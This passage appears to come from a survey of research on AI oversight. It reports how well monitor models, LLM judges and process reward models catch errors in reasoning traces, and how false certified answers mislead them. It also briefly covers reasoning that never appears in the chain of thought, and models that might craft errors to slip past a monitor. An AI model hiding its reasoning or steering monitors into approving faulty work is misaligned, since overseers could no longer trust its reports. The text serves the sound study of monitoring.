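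A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, describes two scenes with identical footage, only one of which contains the diamond. The human simulator answers "yes" for both scenes when asked whether the diamond is still there, while the direct translator answers "yes" only for the scene that contains it. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, but a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

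Human mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse because the human simulator reproduces them and so matches the labels better than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues reason that if training the reporter takes only 10,000 labelled examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would clearly be tolerable.

Even a full solution to the problem of eliciting what a model knows would not guarantee true answers, because it can correct a wrong answer only if the model knows a better one. Christiano and colleagues require only that a model never give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A model that sincerely believes the half-life is 68 minutes meets this requirement when it answers that 16% of the dose remains.

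### When a competent reader can see the error

Some errors are visible to anyone with the right skills. A reader who understands average speed can see that the model took a plain average, and one who doesn't can pass the trace to someone who does. Catching these errors depends mainly on the reader's competence and time.

A false step in a trace doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, as the physics solutions collected by Yeadon and colleagues showed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models often reach correct answers through invalid traces in school-level mathematics too, and more often on harder problems. This can happen even when the model needs the trace to reach the answer. A reader who finds an error therefore has to work out whether the conclusion depends on it.

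### When the error is outside the text

When a trace states a premise without support, such as the wrong half-life, it contains nothing to check the premise against, but the reader can look the premise up or ask the model about it directly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) suggests that asking directly can help. The study gave a small model, Minerva-7B, prompts containing falsehoods about 25 facts and varied only how each prompt introduced the falsehood. On 16 of the facts, the model went wrong when the prompt presupposed the falsehood but not when the prompt presented it as a false premise. The reverse happened on one fact.

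A model may use the wrong half-life during a calculation but give the right one when someone asks for it directly. A reader who sees that the two differ knows to look up the half-life. Even if they match, both may be wrong, because the model may hold a false belief about the number.

Reasoning that the model never wrote down is harder to check, because the reader has no sentence to question. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave open models difficult medical cases and changed individual details about the patients. They examined correct diagnoses that the models had less than a 1% chance of giving without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these diagnoses, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either influence in their traces.

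A model might need its trace to convert laboratory results into familiar units, but take account of the patient's age and sex in a single internal step that it never writes down. This is not necessarily a mistake, since both can be relevant to a diagnosis. But a doctor reading the trace couldn't tell whether the model had given them the right weight.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested unwritten reasoning more directly in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They inserted meaningless text, such as a list of animal names, between a question and the model's answer. The text was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them. It still raised the accuracy of many of the 13 models they tested, by up to 13 percentage points. With such text, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without becoming less accurate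 at its main task.

The tasks were artificial, and not all of the improvement came from hidden work on the question. On one multiplication test, the improvement remained even when the researchers kept the model from using the question while it processed the meaningless text.

Rereading the trace can't reveal such reasoning. Researchers can change details of the prompt and see whether the answer changes, as Bürger and colleagues did. Young recommends monitoring activations when neither the trace nor the answer mentions an influence. These methods can show what affected the decision, but checking whether it is correct still requires other evidence.

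### Asking a second solver

Such evidence can come from a second model, the checker, that answers the question without seeing the trace. Suppose the first model is right on 65% of questions, about the rate in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, and the checker is right on 50%. Suppose also that each question has four options and that the two models are right or wrong independently of each other.

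Out of 1,000 questions, both models are right on 0.65 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 325, and both are wrong on 0.35 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 175. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they choose among the three at random, but might do so 60% of the time if one is especially plausible.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Wrong answers coincide 1/3 of the time | Wrong answers coincide 60% of the time |
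| --- | --- | --- |
| Both give the right answer | 325 | 325 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 58 | 105 |
| They agree | 383 | 430 |
| First model is right when they agree | 85% | 76% |
| First model is right when they disagree | 53% | 57% |

Agreement therefore raises the chance that the first model is right from 65% to 85%, or to 76% if the models' mistakes coincide more often. The checker is useful even though it is less accurate than the model it checks.

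A weaker checker can make agreement misleading. Suppose the checker is right only 30% of the time, slightly better than guessing, and when both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, both models are right on 195 and give the same wrong answer on 147. The first model is then right on only 57% of the questions on which they agree, lower than its overall rate of 65%. Agreement is evidence that the answer is right only if the checker is more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one.

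The same questions can also be hard for different models, which would make agreement weaker evidence than the table suggests. In the study by Li and colleagues, for example, three AI judges all accepted the same faulty analysis of the C code. The checker should also answer before it reads the trace, because Ballon and colleagues found that a faulty trace can mislead a second model.

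## How well do monitors find mistakes when they are not given the answer?

Yeadon and colleagues report that eight monitors working without the right answer averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.637 on hard physics problems, where random guessing scores 0.5. The best monitor reached 0.844. Calculating these scores requires first knowing which solutions contain mistakes. That is hard to establish for real scientific reasoning, but a program can do it exactly for one artificial kind of arithmetic.

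### Arithmetic that a program can check

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* uses iGSM, a generator of school-level word problems that records which quantities in each problem depend on which others. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. The number of salivary glands in each manatee equals the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

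All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea. Each manatee therefore has 39 organs, which leaves 16 after dividing by 23. Multiplying by the number of manatees gives 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14. The answer is 14, and the walruses don't affect it.

The checking program applies four tests to a trace. Each step must use only quantities defined in earlier steps, calculate each new quantity from exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, and get the arithmetic right. The trace must also end with the quantity in the question. A step that adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea, when it should add the number of salivary glands, fails the input test even though both numbers are 21 and the sum is the same.

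The researchers trained small language models on problems of up to 15 operations, always with valid traces, and then tested them on longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23.

A reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed many of these faults. Of the 750 invalid traces, 384 passed every syntax and arithmetic test and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. Most of the remaining 366 contained a sentence that the program could not parse, and none failed on arithmetic.

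The answers usually stayed correct by accident. Among the 377 traces whose main fault was a wrong input, the substitution left the value unchanged in 234, and a later step multiplied the error by zero in another 119. Such accidents are far more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because a quantity can take only 23 values and zeros are frequent. The 31.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often larger models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning on real problems. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on a 30-question 2026 mathematics competition for school students. Of the model's 17 correct answers, two (11.8%) had reasoning that was not fully correct.

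The iGSM counts can also tell us how well a perfect reader of traces would do at judging answers. These are the results for the 4,096 problems with 23 operations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

A monitor that applied the program's tests without error and reported every invalid trace as a wrong answer would catch 1,611 of the 1,720 wrong answers. It would also reject 750 of the 2,376 right ones, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.81. The other 109 wrong answers have valid traces, which is possible because the program checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in each lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in each crocodile.

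The researchers also trained models on traces that belonged to unrelated problems. In one problem, one of these models had to work out how many bones a shark has. It wrote three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they correctly answered about 82% of problems within the range of their training. The unrelated traces did not help, since a model trained to answer without a trace scored 88%. Both kinds of model did well only on short problems, and on problems with 15 operations neither was right more than a quarter of the time.

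Scrambled traces were more useful. When the researchers shuffled the words in the first 30% of each training trace, the resulting model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times the rate without a trace. None of its traces passed the program's tests either. A trace can evidently help a model reach the right answer even when a reader could not follow it as a derivation. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a related result in question answering, where correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems.

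The iGSM models have just 124 million parameters, and the study tested no monitors. Testing monitors on the reasoning of leading models requires people to find the errors.

### How the physics solutions got their labels

Yeadon and colleagues collected their 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the mistakes in them were the models' own rather than planted.

The labellers looked for the earliest step containing a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier working. Missing proofs and abandoned approaches did not count as errors, but a false statement within an abandoned approach did. In an example from their instructions, a body falls from a height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer, but the correct label is still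 step 2. Labellers therefore did not have to decide which error mattered most, but the labels include errors that made no difference.

Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after a further exchange. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing whether a proposed label came from the physicists or the models. The lead author's decision determined the label for 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer but an error in the working.

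When the physicists and the models both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step 43.4% of the time. So when a monitor names a different step from the label, its answer may still be defensible.

### Eight monitors working blind

In the answer-blind test, each monitor received the problem, the numbered solution and the labelling rules. The prompt stated that the monitor did not have the reference answer and should judge from the problem and the physics alone. The monitor reported whether the solution contained an error, which step was the first false step, and how confident it was.

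| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

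Three of the monitors were barely better than chance. The two best monitors scored much higher than the other six, so the average of 0.637 is a poor guide to what a developer could achieve by choosing a monitor carefully. Kimi K3 might have scored higher if the researchers had not limited its reasoning to save money.

Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, provides the best evidence that a monitor can find mistakes without being given the answer. It flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the clean ones. About 45% of all the solutions contained an error. If a user had accepted only the solutions that Fable 5 passed, the share with an error would have fallen to about 19%.

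The best monitors did even better on solutions with wrong answers, which matter most to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the result. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged more than 80% of these solutions. The same figures imply that Fable 5 flagged at most about half of the 24 solutions that had a right answer but an error in the working.

Finding the error was much harder than detecting that there was one. On average, a monitor flagged a faulty solution and correctly named the first wrong step in 26.1% of cases. Uncertain labels explain part of this low rate, which rises to 38.2% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed on the step. Even on these solutions, a person who received a flag would usually have had to search for the mistake.

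The monitors did slightly worse when they were shown the solution one step at a time, as they would be if they were used to stop a model before it finished. Average balanced accuracy fell to 0.614 and exact localisation to 19.6%. Part of the drop comes from the test design, because every step gave a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged at least one step in about 82% of the clean solutions.

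### What a certified answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues repeated the test with the reference answer in the prompt. They presented it first as an unverified suggestion and then as an answer known to be correct. In another version, they showed each monitor its own blind verdict and the certified answer, then let it revise the verdict.

| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy | Exact first error |
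| --- | --- | --- |
| No answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Certified answer after a blind verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

These gains may not reflect better checking. A program that reads none of the working and flags a solution whenever the final answer differs from the certified one does even better. It catches the 83 faulty solutions with wrong answers and misses the 24 with right answers, so its sensitivity is 83/107 = 0.776. It passes all 130 clean solutions. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.888, higher than the monitors' average with the same information, although it cannot locate errors.

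The monitors improved almost entirely on solutions with wrong answers, where this comparison works. Giving them a certified answer raised average recall on these solutions by 0.299, and all eight monitors reached a recall between 0.855 and 0.988. Qwen3-32B, which had been close to chance without the answer, reached 0.962, nearly the same as Fable 5's 0.988.

On the 24 solutions with a right answer and an error in the working, recall fell by 0.083. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the study found no evidence of improvement but did not establish a decline. The prompt had stated that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Across all solutions with right answers, both clean and faulty, average balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the certificate and 0.597 with it.

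After monitors learned the certified answer, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions whose errors they had missed.

Knowing the answer helped the monitors locate errors, but less than it helped them detect that a solution contained one. They missed fewer faulty solutions, but the share of flags placed after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. We would expect this if the monitors worked backwards from a conclusion they knew to be false, although the experiment does not show that they did.

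Blind monitors flagged about half of the 24 errors in right-answer solutions, but this result needs particular caution because only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. The monitors did much better on those two, with an average recall of 0.875, but two solutions are far too few to support a conclusion. A monitor that does not flag a mistake the model later corrected may also be behaving as its user wants, even though this lowers its score under the first-error rule.

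### When the certified answer is false

Comparing solutions with right and wrong answers can't rule out that their errors differ in some other way. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt certified as correct. They ran this experiment on seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3.

They took 82 faulty solutions with wrong answers and gave the monitors a false certificate for each, stating that its wrong answer was correct. In the car problem, this would mean giving a monitor the trace that ends in 45 km/h and a note saying that 45 is known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than with a truthful certificate and 0.389 lower than with no answer at all, so the false certificate made the monitors miss mistakes they would have caught without it.

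The false certificate even led monitors to accept solutions whose errors they could find without it. In 177 cases, a monitor without a certificate had identified the exact first error. The monitors accepted only two of those solutions when given the truthful certificate, but 98 when given the false one.

The researchers also took 50 clean solutions and, for each, gave the monitors a wrong answer from another model, certified as correct. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors blamed a step in the middle of the working that contained no error by the study's labels, when they could have reported only that the conclusion disagreed with the certified answer. A user reading such a report would see a specific criticism of the physics and no sign that the wrong answer in the prompt had led to it.

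Some deference to a certificate is reasonable. In this collection, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with right answers did, so a monitor that trusts the certificate should be less suspicious of a solution that agrees with it. This makes the monitor's score harder for researchers to interpret, because it reflects both trust in the certificate and the ability to check physics. False certificates also occur outside experiments. Many of the reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam turned out to be wrong, and if a model reproduces one of them, a monitor that has the same reference will tend to approve the solution.

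Models do not always follow a supplied answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 models to grade short factual answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. Many of the models disregarded the instruction and rejected answers that matched the false reference because those answers conflicted with the models' prior knowledge. When the false reference was a random name or term, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 almost always followed the reference, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

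The two studies are consistent if a monitor relies on a supplied answer mainly when it has no firm answer of its own. Lee's judges could usually answer correctly themselves, and replacing the reference with the judge's own wrong answer removed the problem. The physics monitors faced questions that even leading models often got wrong. If this explanation is right, a false reference answer is most dangerous on the hardest questions, where a monitor is least able to detect the error.

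A correct reference answer can mislead a judge when many answers would be acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges that looked for errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article made its error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

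### Judging explanations of insecure code

A monitor can easily compare a physics answer with the reference because the answer is usually a number or an expression. An analysis of insecure code is harder to compare because it has several parts. Li and colleagues asked three models whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses. The jury had the reference answer, so this was not an answer-blind test.

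The jury labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, its labels matched the human reviewer's 42% of the time. The reviewer considered 31 of the 59 correct, so a program that labelled every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this baseline on the other two models.

Across all three models, the human reviewer judged 34 analyses incorrect. The jury labelled only four of these incorrect, 27 partially correct and three correct. A user who treated "partially correct" as a warning would therefore have been warned about most of the incorrect analyses, but would also have received many false alarms, because the jury withheld full approval from 17 of DeepSeek-14B's 31 correct analyses. The jury was right about whether an analysis was fully correct 66% of the time, which was not significantly better than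 the baseline. When it had to quote evidence from the code for each part of its verdict, it labelled almost nothing correct.

One of the three analyses the jury accepted outright was the argument about null characters in C, which wrongly claimed that strcpy and strcat would write past the end of the reserved memory. To see why this is wrong, suppose the memory contains c, a, t, a null character, d, o, g and another null character.

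strlen stops at the first null and returns 3, so the program reserves 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 bytes, enough for two copies of the text and one null. strcpy copies "cat" and the null, which takes four bytes. Then strcat replaces that null with a second "cat" and adds a new null, for a total of seven bytes. The letters "dog" are never copied, because both functions stop at the same null as strlen. The result therefore fits exactly, unless the text is so long that the size calculation overflows.

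The jury had all the code it needed to work this out. The model's explanation is plausible because programmers often make mistakes with null characters and buffer sizes. A reader who recognises the pattern may not trace the functions byte by byte.

People did better with the same material, though not perfectly. A second expert reviewed DeepSeek-14B's analyses, and the two experts' judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15.

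A second jury, with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also did better. It correctly judged whether an analysis was fully correct 71% of the time for DeepSeek-14B, against a baseline of 53%, and 81% of the time for QwQ-32B, against a baseline of 65%. However, the Google model returned usable votes on fewer than a third of the DeepSeek-14B cases, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. They also deliberately included more cases that monitors get wrong than a random sample would contain, so the study's figures do not estimate an ordinary error rate. Another limitation is that one person labelled most of the analyses.

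### Would stronger monitors solve the problem?

One obvious objection to all these results is that monitors will improve. The physics study supports this, since its two strongest blind monitors were far ahead of the rest. Li and colleagues agree, noting that newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 have appeared since they submitted their paper and will probably be better monitors.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctoral-level training label 888 undergraduate- and graduate-level proofs written by models. The experts separated fatal errors from errors that a small correction would fix, which avoids a weakness of the first-error rule. The monitors saw the problem and the proof. A second model, given the expert's analysis, judged whether each monitor had rejected a proof for the right reason.

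| Monitor | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best of the 11 models at writing undergraduate-level proofs, but it accepted most of the invalid ones, as did the far weaker GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-5.5 rejected many more invalid proofs but also rejected a fifth of the valid ones, nearly always because it objected to conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. On a subset of doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones (rank correlation 0.784). The correlation with their overall scores as monitors was much weaker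 (0.214), because some of the better proof writers also rejected more valid proofs. Greater mathematical ability therefore helps a monitor find errors, but it doesn't determine how strict the monitor will be.

These proofs were harder to judge than average because the researchers kept only those on which a smaller model's verdicts were inconsistent.

Developers can adjust how strict a monitor is. Kong's team trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert labels and further examples of correct proofs. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs outside its training data, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid ones and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones. Before training, the smaller model had rejected only 51.6% of the invalid proofs, so expert labels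 and repeated checks made up for a large difference in general ability.

Prompts also affect how well monitors perform. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on competition-level proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, though up to about 25% less consistent. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least on problems of this level, some of the apparent weakness of monitors comes from how people prompt them. The gap between models seems to widen on harder material. On the recent, open-ended mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), open models were worse than closed ones at finding false steps, with a few exceptions.

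Making a monitor more capable does not help when it lacks the relevant facts. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

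The researchers compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten, on a test of whether claims agreed with a source document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the worst judge with the document did much better than the best judge without it. In a related test, a judge that saw only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. The monitor may therefore need only the relevant entry from the table of isotopes.

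Kumar and colleagues studied finished answers rather than reasoning traces. Their finding also applies less strongly to physics and mathematics, where a capable monitor can often supply the missing knowledge or work it out. A stronger model that has learned the half-life of fluorine-18 will catch the error that a weaker one misses. But a monitor that cannot see a patient's file or a company's accounts cannot determine what was in them, however capable it is.

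The more capable physics monitors also missed many more wrong solutions when the prompt certified the wrong answer as correct. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of wrong-answer solutions when it was given no answer, but 19.2% when given the false certification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. With the false certification, both flagged fewer of these solutions than any other monitor in the experiment did when given no answer.

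Revising a response based on a poor monitor's feedback can make it worse. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its responses using feedback from a judge that could not see the task, including the instructions the responses had to follow. The share of instructions satisfied fell from 84% to 70%, whereas it rose to 87% when they told the system to revise without feedback. The drop was nearly as large in a less extreme test, where the judge saw the user's request but not the specific constraints.

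### Errors that nobody has tested enough

The most important case for oversight is an argument that fails but reaches a right answer, or an answer nobody can check. The physics study found two such solutions with right answers among 237. At that rate, researchers would need to label about 6,000 solutions to collect 50 of them, so nobody yet knows how reliably a blind monitor would catch them. The errors in the physics study were also all ordinary mistakes. A model trying to get a false argument past its monitor might produce errors that are harder to find.

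The labels also limit what the test can show, because the physicists and the AI models often disagreed about whether a solution contained an error. For 63 solutions that no physicist labelled, the initial labels came from Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted most of the invalid proofs in Kong's test. GPT-5.5's challenges will have caught some of the errors Claude missed, but perhaps not all. If a monitor finds a real error in a solution labelled clean, the test counts it as a false alarm.

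Once a monitor is better at finding mistakes than the people who label its test, agreement with their labels no longer measures how good it is. Li and colleagues recommend finding evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of the trace. For a claimed security flaw, that means running the exploit to see whether it works.

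## What do process reward models measure?

The monitors in the physics study were general models following a prompt, but researchers have also trained models to judge reasoning. An outcome reward model learns to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, and a process reward model learns to score each step. Step scores could in principle reveal unsound reasoning behind a right answer, which checking only the final answer can't. But a process reward model learns to predict its training labels, and some common labels measure whether a step leads to the right answer rather than whether the step is true.

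### Step labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome reward models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For the outcome reward model, a program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. For the process reward model, annotators read each solution beside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Annotators therefore didn't have to decide whether a later step was right when it built on a false one.

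The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. So even these early labels mixed the truth of a step with its consequences.

A language model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model helped to choose one of them. The final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome reward model and 14.1% with the process reward model. Among solutions with the right answer, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively contained a false step, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. Majority voting without a reward model did far worse, with wrong answers 22.3% of the time and false steps in 11.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer. Unexpectedly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on,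 though Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder competition problems. Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first negative step. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen in training, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

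Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to how much information each label gives the model. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so a label that locates the error is much more informative than one that only marks the attempt as wrong. The main comparison is uneven because the two reward models had very different training data. Step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, with the large process reward model replacing the human annotators.

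### From step scores to a verdict

A step score is usually the reward model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. To rank this solution against others, a developer needs a single number, which could be the product of the scores, 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15, or the lowest score, 0.2. The product treats each score as the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier steps are. To locate the first error, the developer sets a threshold, say 0.5, and takes the first step that scores below it, here the third.

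The choice between the product and the minimum of the step scores matters for long solutions. Fifty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.36, while ten such steps have a product of 0.82, so the product favours short solutions even when no step looks suspicious. The minimum is 0.98 for both, but it can be the same whether a solution has one doubtful step or five. Lightman and colleagues got their best results with the product.

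*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step and gives an example from a Hungarian school exam. A sequence starts at 18, changes by the same amount at each term, and has the same sum after six terms as after seven. The seventh term must be 0, so the sequence falls by 3 each time and the answer, its 13th term, is −18. One solution added six eighteens to get 90 instead of 108 and ended at −8. An outcome reward model scored this solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73. The process reward model scored the faulty sum 0.53 and two later steps 0.38, while the reported steps of the correct solution all scored at least 0.85.

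### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* trains its process reward model without human step labels, to avoid their cost. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, it cuts the solution off after that step, has a second model called the completer finish it eight times, and counts how many of the eight final answers match the reference answer.

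Suppose a step in the car problem is "the average speed is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h". In five of eight continuations, the completer uses this figure and answers 45. In the other three, it checks the figure against the total time and corrects it to 40, the reference answer, so the step's soft label is 3/8 = 0.375. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, so this false step gets a hard label of 1, the same as a true one.

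True steps can also get poor labels. If the problem is difficult and only one continuation in eight succeeds, a correct opening step gets 0.125, a third of the false car step's score. If the completer has a 5% chance of finishing correctly from a true step, there is a 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% chance that all eight attempts fail and the hard label is 0. The label depends on the problem's difficulty and the completer's ability as well as on the step.

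Sampling more continuations makes the soft label a more precise estimate of the chance of success. A result of 0.375 has a standard error of about 0.17 with eight continuations and about 0.07 with 50. But more sampling makes the hard label worse at catching false steps. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing a false step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight, and about 97% with 32.

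*Math-Shepherd* reports this effect in a sample of 160 steps labelled by hand. The hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. The paper still used hard labels in training, because they fitted a standard language-model pipeline and the resulting scorers performed about equally well.

Their process reward model was also better at choosing solutions to competition problems than one trained on Lightman's human labels. They attribute this to a dataset four times as large and to solutions that came from models similar to the ones under test. The result doesn't show that the automatic labels are more accurate. Their model's score measures how likely a solution is to end in the right answer, so a developer can reasonably use it to choose between solutions, but a reader who wants to know whether the third step is true needs a different score.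 Researchers use the name "process reward model" for models that produce either score.

### Plausible wrong steps

A better test of whether a model recognises false steps is to compare its verdicts with human labels that mark the first error in a solution, if there is one. ProcessBench does this for solutions to mathematics problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model is right on a faulty solution only if it names the exact first wrong step, and on a clean solution only if it finds no error. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on faulty and clean solutions. A model that is right on 60% of faulty solutions and 90% of clean ones scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72. A model that approves everything scores 0, whereas its balanced accuracy, the simple average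 of the two accuracies, would be 0.5.

Process reward models commonly approve too many steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that a strong 7-billion-parameter scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps on the PRMBench test while rejecting only about 4% of the correct ones. They trace the problem partly to the training data. In Lightman's collection, only 14.2% of the solutions are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake. A scorer that learns from steps one at a time can do well on such data by approving whatever looks plausible.

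The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the scorer on pairs of steps that could follow the same unfinished solution, and rewards it for scoring the right step above the wrong one. This cut the share of wrong steps accepted to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps rejected to 12.7%. The scorer's balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.70, while GPT-4o, an older general model working from a prompt, scored 0.71 on the same test. Some trained scorers approve too little rather than too much. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its own checks, rejected nearly half of the right steps.

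Most of PRISM's wrong steps came from a shortcut: the researchers took a later step from the same solution and labelled it a wrong next step because it came too early. In a solution to a quadratic equation, this could be a line that states the correct root before the working that leads to it. Such a line is true, so a low score from PRISM can mean that a step is either premature or false.

Accepting wrong solutions does more harm than rejecting right ones when the scorer chooses among many candidates. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate solutions are right, and a yes-or-no scorer approves all of them along with half of the 80 wrong ones. A random choice among the 60 approved solutions is right a third of the time, and generating more candidates doesn't help because the proportions stay the same. In general, if a share p of the candidates is right and the scorer approves a share α of the wrong ones,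 the limit is

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

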